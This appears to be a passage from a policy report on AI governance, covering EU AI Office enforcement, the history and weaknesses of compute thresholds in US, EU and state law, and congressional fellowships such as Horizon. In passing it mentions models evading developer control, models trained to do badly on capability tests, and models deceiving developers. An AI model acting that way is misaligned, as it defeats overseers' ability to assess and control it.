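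The Commission also has to be willing to use its powers. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of a think tank that works with the AI Office, warns that the Act could bring no meaningful penalties even for plain violations. It cites weak enforcement of the EU's social media law. But the EU fined large technology companies billions of euros in the last week of July 2026 alone, despite President Trump's anger at such fines.

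By early December the Office's known enforcement still consisted of requests for information, which is normal for a regulator four months into its powers. Benifei wants the Commission to give the Office the money, expertise and political backing to act immediately. Seventy-one people can fairly easily send questions to 30 companies, but to challenge the answers they would have to run their own tests on the models, and for that the Office depends mainly on the 40 or so people in its safety unit.

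## The training-compute threshold: an early rule that spread

The EU applies its heaviest duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A similar threshold entered US policy in October 2023, when President Biden ordered companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The order lasted less than fifteen months, but California and New York have since put the same figure into law.

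### What the number measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. People often confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press story about the thresholds published by ABC News, makes this mistake.

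A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in the model) takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. So a reasonable estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

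For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, this gives:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

That total is just over the American threshold and twelve times the European one. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the total. If this model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25, still above the European threshold but far below the American one.

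Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at full speed for a week. Ten thousand of them would need over a year to train the trillion-parameter model. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $70 million, against $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run. These costs cover only the final training run, not staff or earlier experiments.

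### Who proposed 10^26

The public record points mainly to the research institute RAND as the source of the rule. In April 2023 its president, Jason Matheny, who had recently worked in the Biden White House, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report large training runs. He gave 10^27 "bit operations" as an example. If an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, that is about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations, fairly close to the later threshold.

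On 19 September his colleague Jeff Alstott, another former White House official, proposed the exact number to senators. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he said that security requirements could apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before". Biden signed the order six weeks later.

The influential paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) also mentions 10^26 FLOP as one possible threshold, but makes no definite recommendation. The paper first appeared in July, but its current text dates from a week after the order, so Alstott's testimony is better evidence of who proposed the number to the government.

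Accounts differ on how much of the order RAND wrote. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz demanded documents from RAND in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section that contains the threshold. A RAND spokesperson had described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz portrayed the order as part of a censorship campaign, and he exaggerated when he wrote that it contained all six of Alstott's proposals. Alstott had wanted independent assessments of new models and a way to hold back unsafe ones, but the order only required companies to report the results of their own tests.

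Even by RAND's account, a few people who understood advanced AI helped shape the first American rule about it. Their influence on the 10^26 FLOP threshold was probably modest. GPT-4, the largest well-known model at the time, had used about a fifth of that amount, so anyone looking for a round number just above existing models would have chosen the same one. Their contribution to the rule's legal basis is more impressive. Matheny had suggested the Defense Production Act six months before the White House used it, and without that law the reports might have been voluntary.

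### What governments copied and what they changed

Under the 2023 order, a company that planned to train a model above the threshold had to tell the government. It also had to report how it protected the model from theft and the results of its safety tests. Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations, because even a fairly small one might help someone design a pathogen. The commerce secretary could change both thresholds.

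*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) predicted that companies above the line would "spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies". Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he had a direct interest in the issue. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates a much smaller burden. It says the detailed rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

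President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department abandoned its proposed rule. No known model had yet crossed 10^26 FLOP, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). The order had therefore applied only to models that companies were planning or training in private. The government may have received some reports, but the public saw no result from the threshold.

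The EU had meanwhile adopted the same kind of rule with a lower threshold. European negotiators may have borrowed the idea from Biden's order, which came less than six weeks before their deal, but they were already discussing a special tier for the most capable models in October. Their threshold of 10^25 covered models already on the market, such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law and can apply the heavier duties to a model below it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) notes that the European count includes fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and the production of synthetic training data, while most estimates include only the main training run.

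In California, State Senator Scott Wiener used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, and later added a second condition, that the computing had to cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, this raised the effective threshold to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. They also cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so the threshold would have risen automatically to nearly 3 × 10^26 FLOP by late 2026.

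Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He warned that this limit could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which has the same compute figure and copies wording directly from the federal order. Both the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) refer to "a quantity of computing power greater than" that figure, and both count integer as well as floating-point operations. But Wiener dropped the cost test and reserved the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 also counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

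The duties became lighter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits and set penalties of up to 30% of a model's computing cost for repeated violations. SB 53 requires no such audits and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Under SB 53, large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These risks include a model evading its developer's control, if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Large developers therefore have a legal duty concerning loss of control, but the law does not let state officials stop a release.

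New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored in the Assembly by Alex Bores, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it originally combined a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a $100 million cost test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

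The federal government has since chosen a different criterion. Under President Trump's order of June 2026, officials use classified tests of models' abilities in cyberattacks and cyber defence to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for the definition. The National Security Agency makes the formal decision about each model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

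| Measure | Which models it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Over 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Over 10^25 FLOP, and others the Commission selects | In force |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Over 10^26 FLOP, with most duties limited to companies with revenue over $500 million | In force |
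| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Over 10^26 FLOP, with a similar revenue test | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order, 2026 | Those that officials select through classified cyber tests | In force |

The duties in the state laws spread to Congress more clearly than the compute threshold did. According to EY (2026), the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 included SB 53's transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections, as well as the outside audits that California had dropped. If Congress had passed it, the state laws would have lost much of their force, but several of their ideas would have applied nationwide.

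The idea did not spread everywhere. In early 2025 observers thought a British AI bill might include a compute threshold, and Chinese scholars had proposed one too. Britain had no such law at the end of 2026.

### Whether compute still tracks risk

The case for measuring compute depends on three correlations. Models trained with more compute make fewer errors in predicting text, models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous. Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds but accept that all three correlations are imperfect, and call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) advises against using compute directly for high-stakes decisions.

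The relationship also changes as methods improve. Pistillo and colleagues cite research that finds better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. If that rate held for the 38 months from October 2023 to December 2026, the compute needed to match a 10^26 model from 2023 would now be:

10^26 ÷ 2^(38/9) ≈ 5 × 10^24 FLOP

A developer could therefore build a model as capable as those the White House had in mind in 2023 and stay under even the European threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came close to demonstrating this. It built its reasoning system R1, released in January 2025, on a model trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, based on 37 billion parameters used for each of 14.8 trillion tokens. Winter and Bullock use DeepSeek to show how fast SB 1047's $100 million test would have become obsolete, since the final training run apparently cost less than $6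 million. But the run also used only about a thirtieth of the compute the bill required, so the bill would not have covered the model even without the cost test.

Work done after the main training run makes this worse. Heim and Koessler report that such work can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute would, although in 2024 it usually took only about 1% extra compute. Partly because the extra compute was so small, they advised regulators to count only the main run. That advice is outdated, because developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning, and California was right to include it. A model can also do better by using more compute on each answer, which none of these thresholds measure.

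Some dangerous systems have always been small. Researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-design program, and made it search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it found tens of thousands, including known chemical weapons. The 2023 order set a lower compute threshold for biological models, but California did not copy that provision.

Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in a 2024 paper quoted by ABC News. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. His objection is much weaker than hers, because none of these laws bans a model for being large, and the company developing it would only have had to send some reports.

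Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker that a threshold is only supposed to be a first filter. Regulators would use it to choose which models to examine, then use tests of those models' abilities to decide which safeguards each one needs. A company can work out the compute before it starts training, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. Tests of ability can be run only after the model exists, and a developer could train a model to do badly on them. The filter also spares small companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and each does so once or twice a year.

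This is a good answer to the complaint that the line covers harmless models, since further tests can clear them, but not to the complaint that it misses dangerous ones, since nobody has to examine models below the line. The EU can at least add such models individually. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation may then be needed.

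Changing the threshold is hard because there are arguments for both lowering and raising it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The reasons to raise it are that computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies, and that some large models turn out to be safe. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a threshold that falls automatically as models do better on standard tests. Someone would still have to choose the tests, and a regulator without technical staff would struggle to do that well.

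SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature, so the law is less flexible than the order it copied. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal law or regulation, as far as this suits the purposes of SB 53. Alignment would be awkward if Congress adopted the 2026 order's approach, because California wants companies to know early whether a law applies to them and outsiders to be able to check, and a classified test of a finished model allows neither.

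Testing models directly still has a large advantage because officials learn something about the danger itself. But the 2026 order covers only cyber abilities, so a model unusually good at deceiving its developer or designing pathogens could fall outside it.

### What lasted from the rules on recombinant DNA

Three years is too short a time to show whether a rule about AI will last. Biologists wrote early rules for recombinant DNA half a century ago, and the results of those rules are now fairly clear.

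In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the dangers. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. They set out four levels of laboratory containment and prohibited some experiments.

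The dangers proved much smaller than many had feared. NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and repeatedly afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary good laboratory practice. Congress had considered several bills on the subject but passed none, so NIH could make these changes without its approval. In 1986 the White House published a framework that divided responsibility for biotechnology products among the Food and Drug Administration, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Agriculture under existing laws.

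The moratorium lasted only about seven months, and most of the strict containment requirements were gone within a decade, but the institutions lasted much longer. NIH still publishes the guidelines, and research institutions that receive NIH funding for this work must still run biosafety committees. Researchers still match containment to risk, and the three agencies still share responsibility roughly as the White House set out in 1986.

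If AI rules follow the same path as the DNA rules, the 10^26 threshold will probably disappear from the law before companies stop telling governments about their most capable models. But the analogy is weak in two ways. NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, whereas AI companies raise their own money. Also, most changes to the DNA rules loosened them, which researchers welcomed. Better algorithms create pressure to lower a compute threshold, and companies have good reason to resist a stricter rule.

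One part of the biotechnology system also lasted longer than it should have. In 1987 the Department of Agriculture began regulating genetically modified plants as possible plant pests, usually because developers had used DNA from a bacterium that attacks plants. In 2016 it decided that a mushroom edited with CRISPR, a newer technique, fell outside the rules because it contained no such DNA. The department was regulating products based on how developers made them rather than how dangerous they were, and compute thresholds have a similar weakness. It replaced the rules only in 2020, and a federal court threw out the replacement in 2024.

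### The objection that early rules fix mistakes in place

Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047 and later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is the critic most associated with the worry that this will happen with AI. On this view, legislators who act before they understand a technology write their guesses into law, and those guesses are then hard to remove. If they guess that the danger depends on a model's size, later laws may keep using size long after the danger has come to depend on something else.

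In 2025 Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies according to features such as how much they spend on AI research, instead of regulating models according to their compute. A company that spends billions would then be covered however it trained its models. SB 53 partly takes this approach with its revenue test. The EU would find it harder to switch because, as Winter and Bullock point out, legislators wrote the Act's focus on models into the statute. That choice has already caused confusion about when a modified model counts as a new one.

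Some rules do go out of date almost at once. Winter and Bullock mention the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping shortly before the personal computer made most of it irrelevant. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, describes how China issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated media, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the Chinese government had new rules on generative AI in force by the following August, which weakens the example as evidence for Ball's objection, because it shows that an outdated rule isn't always hard to replace.

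Critics also fear, with some reason, that a mild rule will lead to a severe one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* treats compute thresholds as a step towards a system in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky models. That might be a good outcome, but people who dislike it have a reason to oppose the thresholds too.

The threshold's history partly supports the objection. The White House set the figure just above the training compute of 2023 models, and California adopted the same figure two years later, although methods had changed a good deal by then. The figure seems to have spread because it already existed. But the early rule did not bind the federal government, which dropped the figure in a day and was using a different test by mid-2026.

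### Waiting also has costs

Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that governments should not wait for certainty about the best rules before acting, because a regulatory system takes a long time to build and AI advances quickly. Winter and Bullock agree that building one takes a long time, but they propose "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now while spending whatever it takes to be able to regulate well later.

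They assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how to manage it, that its military uses make some government oversight inevitable, and that the necessary institutions will take years to build. If these assumptions are right, a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will have to act before it has the staff, information or legal powers to do so competently.

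Events two months after the essay came out fit this prediction quite well. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models through export controls, which Congress had not designed for that purpose. A government with a larger testing centre and a clear law might have made the same decision, but companies would at least have known what to expect.

Winter and Bullock recommend:

- requiring developers to report sensitive information to the government and publish the rest
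- outside audits, and protection for employees who report serious dangers
- secure ways for governments to share what they learn
- letting an agency decide which models a law covers, so that it can update the definition
- more government testing, and support for independent testers

They consider almost any public spending on this worthwhile, even if a given measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, because the remaining 5% could affect one of the most important changes in history. 80,000 Hours used the same reasoning for government careers, and it has the same weakness here, since nobody knows whether the chance is 5% or far smaller. It also assumes that the measure does no harm. But reporting and testing cost little compared with the amounts at stake, so the case for them doesn't need such an extreme argument.

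A more serious problem is that governments may not have time to build capacity before they legislate. If AI companies use AI to speed up their research, as AISI's directors warned in November 2026, the time between clear evidence of danger and the danger itself could be shorter than the time it takes to pass a law. Winter and Bullock accept that stronger rules may become necessary, and they want agencies to have flexible powers in advance. But the less time there is, the more those powers have to resemble the early regulation Winter and Bullock would rather avoid, such as authority to stop a release.

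Flexible rules can be short-lived. The 2023 order was close to what Winter and Bullock recommend, because it required little more than reports and let the commerce secretary revise the threshold, but a new president revoked it on his first day in office. SB 53's threshold is much harder to update but has already lasted more than a year, and the National Law Review lists duties that companies must now meet under it. Congress could get some durability and some flexibility by putting the duty to report in a statute and leaving the threshold to an agency, much as the EU has done. The agency would need staff who can tell when the threshold no longer identifies the dangerous models.

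## Fellowships that place people in Congress and agencies

For about two decades the US Congress had its own experts on new technology. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, under a board of six senators and six representatives split evenly between the parties. By the 1990s OTA had about 140 permanent staff and an annual budget of just over $20 million. It published some 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence, and usually set out several options for Congress instead of recommending one. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and defunded OTA the following year, as part of a wider effort to reduce Congress's own budget.

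Other congressional bodies do some of OTA's old work. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions. The Government Accountability Office, which mainly audits federal programmes, has published technology assessments since 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019. But neither puts a specialist in a member's office. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, reported in October that apparently no member of the House employed anyone to work only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who has sponsored AI safety bills, was about to hire the first. In other offices, one person usually handles AI along with several other subjects and gets most technical information from committee staff.

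Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a review written for donors, quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI, though he later investigated AI staff with outside funding. Several nonprofits now try to supply the missing expertise by choosing people who know a technology, teaching them how government works and paying them to work in a congressional office or agency for a year or so.

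### How a placement works

Remco Zwetsloot started the Horizon Fellowship after recruiting staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Washington think tank that studied chip exports. Zwetsloot explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that in 2019, many people who knew AI well had no policy experience, so hiring them was risky. He often found it easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, helped set up the fellowship and provided almost $3 million for its first class in 2022. A separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, now runs the fellowship.

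Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for its 2027 fellows. Applicants don't need policy experience. They answer written questions, attend interviews and take a short paid work test. Those selected train part-time and online from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy.

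In April and May the fellows choose which offices to approach. Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews, but each office decides whom to take. Most fellows get several offers, and nearly all find a place.

Horizon then pays the salary, so the office gets a full-time staff member at no cost. Standard fellows in the 2027 class will have a base salary of $130,000 and stay for a year, or possibly two. Junior fellows stay for six months, on a base salary of $78,000. Horizon has also added a senior grade for people with about 12 years of experience, which pays at least $190,000. The host office directs and supervises the work, so fellows work on whatever the office needs. More than 90% of former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government.

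By early 2026, more than 80 fellows had taken up posts, according to a job advertisement from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Another 35 were due to follow that year, in Horizon's largest class so far. Earlier classes had averaged about 20 a year. The total of roughly 115 is more than half of the 200 entrants that 80,000 Hours wanted in 2019, but far fewer of these fellows work on AGI safety in government, because some go to think tanks and many specialise in biotechnology. Zwetsloot's examples of early fellows' work include checking AI tools for fairness, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia. One fellow helped run the government's programme of free COVID tests and masks.

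Fellows' expertise varies too. Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes* profiles a 2025 economics graduate who went straight from college to the House Energy and Commerce Committee as a Horizon AI policy fellow. The committee covers commercial AI regulation, so this was an influential placement for someone so new. An able generalist can do useful work there, but doesn't give Congress the expertise of someone who has trained or tested a large model. In Horizon's 2027 class, junior fellows can go only to think tanks.

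### TechCongress, GovAI and Brussels

TechCongress is the programme most like Horizon, but it places people only in Congress and its fellows cover technology in general. Its *Where They're Serving* (2026) announces placements for its sixteenth group, 15 technologists who advise House and Senate offices and committees on AI and other subjects, from data privacy to energy. The fellows had three weeks of orientation before starting, much less than Horizon's three months of part-time training. They include an engineer interested in export controls, who works with the Republican staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and a cryptography specialist in the office of Democratic senator Ron Wyden (TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2026)).

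The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London focuses more on AGI safety, but its fellows work at GovAI rather than in government. Its main fellowship is a three-month research project supervised by an expert. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of participants that year as 74 in one place and 81 in another. By the higher figure, the programme more than doubled in a year, partly because GovAI added a group in Washington. Another 15 people had one-year research posts. GovAI also lent some of its staff to the UK's science department and to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris. This is its closest equivalent to a Horizon placement.

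In Brussels, the Talos Fellowship trains Europeans for careers in AI policy and places some of them with think tanks for a few months. Graduates who want to work at the EU AI Office still have to get through the European Commission's slow hiring process, so a programme like this can prepare people for the Office but can't fill its vacancies.

| Programme | Fellows | Length | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
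| Horizon Fellowship | 35 in 2026 | 6 or 12 months, with a possible second term | Congress, federal agencies and think tanks |
| TechCongress | 15 in 2026 | About a year | Congress |
| GovAI seasonal fellowships | 74 or 81 in 2025 | 3 months | GovAI, in London or Washington |
| GovAI research scholars | 15 in 2025 | A year | GovAI, with some secondments |

### The Politico investigation

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were helping Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, lead the Senate's work on AI. Each had one of these fellows, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). So did Richard Blumenthal, a senior member of a committee that had just unveiled plans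 to license AI. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Politico linked the fellows to a network pushing Washington to concentrate on long-term risks. Critics feared that this would distract Congress from more immediate rules that would restrict technology companies.

Politico showed convincingly that outside money had put people close to important decisions. People who want more AGI specialists in government would call that a success. But the placements alone don't show whether the fellows changed what the senators did, because a senator who was already worried about advanced AI would be more likely to ask for an AI fellow. Whatever influence the fellows had, Congress still had not passed a law regulating frontier AI three years later.

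The critics had a better case on conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objects to fellows working on policies in which their funder has an interest. The Washington Examiner reported that in 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The transfer meant he would no longer profit personally from the stake, but it didn't change the foundation's views about AI.

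Zwetsloot replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon had run the fellowship independently from the start and took no policy positions. Horizon's rules require it to refuse money from donors who want a specific policy outcome. He also said that some people who have worked at large AI companies become quite critical of them.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that a donor gives the fellows instructions, but it is less convincing about how fellows are selected. Horizon says it does not screen for ideology, but a programme that Open Philanthropy helped to start probably attracts many people who already share its concerns. The fellows disagree with one another, however. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some doubt the case for export controls, and some have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI.

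### The rules on outside pay

An office in the executive branch can take such a fellow under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits and universities lend staff to a federal agency under a written agreement and keep paying them. Agencies don't have to report these loans to the government's central personnel office, so outsiders struggle to count them. Cruz complained about the lack of reporting in a July 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), and he was right that it makes oversight harder.

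The government sometimes reimburses the employer that pays the salary. Benjamin Buchanan, a CSET researcher who joined the Biden White House under the act, stayed on Georgetown University's payroll, and the government repaid Georgetown every month. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that President Trump had used the act to bring in AI experts.

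A House office can accept a fellow on an outside salary if the fellowship is mainly educational, but the fellow may not do work that benefits the sponsor. The Senate requires anyone who works full-time in an office for more than 90 days without a government salary to agree in writing to follow its code of conduct. These rules work well when a sponsor wants a contract or a tax break, but they are hard to apply to a foundation that wants the government to take a particular danger more seriously, because almost any work on AI could serve that purpose.

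### Whether the attacks had any effect

In 2024 Cruz demanded lists of outside-paid staff from four federal agencies, arguing that "Big Tech" was using these staff to shape AI policy for its own benefit (Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*). His main examples were Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Both men had made fortunes in technology, but that is weaker evidence of Big Tech influence than a payment from Facebook or Google would be.

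That November Cruz asked the Justice Department whether GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent, citing its work with the British AI Safety Institute and its comments on US policy. GovAI told FedScoop that it was strictly independent and would cooperate if required (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*). A year later David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, claimed that wealthy donors had manufactured public distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). He relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces much of the funding for groups that want strict regulation to a few donors connected with effective altruism.

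Critics quoted in Politico feared that the fellows would protect AI companies from regulation, whereas Sacks objected to groups that he thought wanted far too much regulation. Cruz combined the two complaints by arguing that heavy rules protect established companies from new competitors. Heavy rules sometimes do this, but showing that it happened here would require evidence about particular rules, and Cruz didn't connect any fellow to one in his letter.

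The attacks did not visibly reduce recruitment or placement. Horizon's largest class came after most of them, and applications to GovAI rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. In autumn 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, so Republicans were evidently still willing to accept them. Horizon also recruited for the executive branch in 2026 through a new AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced people as soon as possible in offices working on AI security (Opportunity Desk (2026)).

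Horizon has also built ties with conservatives. It ran a workshop in 2026 with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that has a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, and many participants in earlier workshops later joined one of the two organisations' programmes (Harvard University (2026)). It is unclear whether Horizon built these ties in response to the attacks, but they probably help fellows find places under a Republican administration.

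Some damage would be hard to see, such as an office quietly deciding not to interview a fellow or a good candidate deciding not to apply. The administration's attacks on effective altruism in September 2026 also came too late to affect that year's class. The next class will be a better test of the damage. Horizon planned to make most of its offers for 2027 by the end of November, and those fellows will look for places in the spring.

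### What fellows have achieved

Buchanan had the clearest documented influence, though he was a senior academic on loan and not a trainee. Semafor, a news site, called him a key architect of the Biden administration's restrictions on chip exports to China. His case shows that the legal route can put a specialist where an important decision is made. It is little evidence of how much influence a typical fellow has, because most fellows have less experience and a much more junior boss.

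The evidence is thinner for Horizon fellows. One worked on the House Foreign Affairs Committee "supporting export controls", according to a profile Horizon published. Another, a data scientist, worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, studying how export controls could reduce risks from AI and biology combined. Both received offers to continue working in government. These accounts describe what the fellows worked on, but it is unclear what would have been different without them.

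A bill by Senator Jim Banks shows how difficult it is to judge a fellow's influence. Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office in August 2025 when he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office had also worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. When the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, Banks's office did not reply. The fellow may have drafted it or may have worked on something else. Many people who worry about China support export controls for reasons unrelated to AGI, so the bill could easily have existed without any fellow.

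Fellowship programmes have an interest in claiming credit. For instance, Stanford HAI's *AI, Ethics, and Public Service* (2023) credits the institute's first group of technology fellows with helping to develop White House policy on AI. These contributions may be real, but so many people work on an executive order that one person's part in it is rarely visible.

Fellows' careers are easier to track than their influence. Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former Horizon fellows and other people in US policy. All the fellows it interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to stay. Founders Pledge still considered it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. GovAI reports that about 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing, while others are studying, in temporary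 posts or working in other fields.

Neither GovAI's 60% nor Horizon's 90% comes with a comparison group. Both programmes choose ambitious people who already want to work in policy, and many of them would have found a way in without help. The number of people a class adds is:

people added = fellows × (share who stay in policy − share who would have entered anyway)

A class of 35 with 90% staying adds about 21 people if 30% would have entered anyway, about 10 if 60% would have, and between three and four if 80% would have. The true share is unknown, but a programme could estimate it by following the applicants who narrowly missed a place, much as researchers compared referendums that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. GovAI has recently built a database of its former fellows' careers, which provides half of the data such a study needs.

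Even a good study of fellows' careers would not measure their effect on policy. When a fellow takes a permanent job, that effect depends on how differently the next candidate would have acted. This comparison matters less during the fellowship, because the office usually gets an extra person without giving up a paid post.

### Many applicants, few posts

GovAI received 18,000 applications for 81 places in 2025, or about 222 per place. The ratio was higher in 2024, about 269 to one, because GovAI had room for only 36 people. Some people may have applied more than once, and many applicants were probably unsuitable. But if one application in twenty came from someone who could do the work, GovAI turned away more than 800 good applications in 2025.

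That is hard to reconcile with a simple shortage of people. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, reports that expertise in government bodies is usually "uncomfortably scarce". Both can be true, because government has few posts for AI specialists, fills them slowly and often wants experience that can only be gained inside. Applicants also don't match every need. GovAI's fellowship mostly trains researchers, but GovAI found urgent demand in the field for managers, communicators and people who can deal with policymakers, and opened a separate track for them in 2026.

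The government can also hire people directly. President Biden's hiring surge had brought only 150 people into AI roles by April 2024. In March 2024, the Commerce Department asked Congress for 33 more full-time posts at its standards agency for AI research, standards and testing. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced a much larger programme called the US Tech Force, which aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists for one or two years, starting in spring 2026 (Euronews). Most recruits would be early in their careers. Their main task is to modernise the government's technology, so few are likely to work on the dangers of AGI.

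Direct hiring through the Tech Force doesn't remove the conflicts of interest that worry Horizon's critics. Participating companies can send experienced employees on leave to train and mentor the recruits, and those employees may expect to return to their companies.

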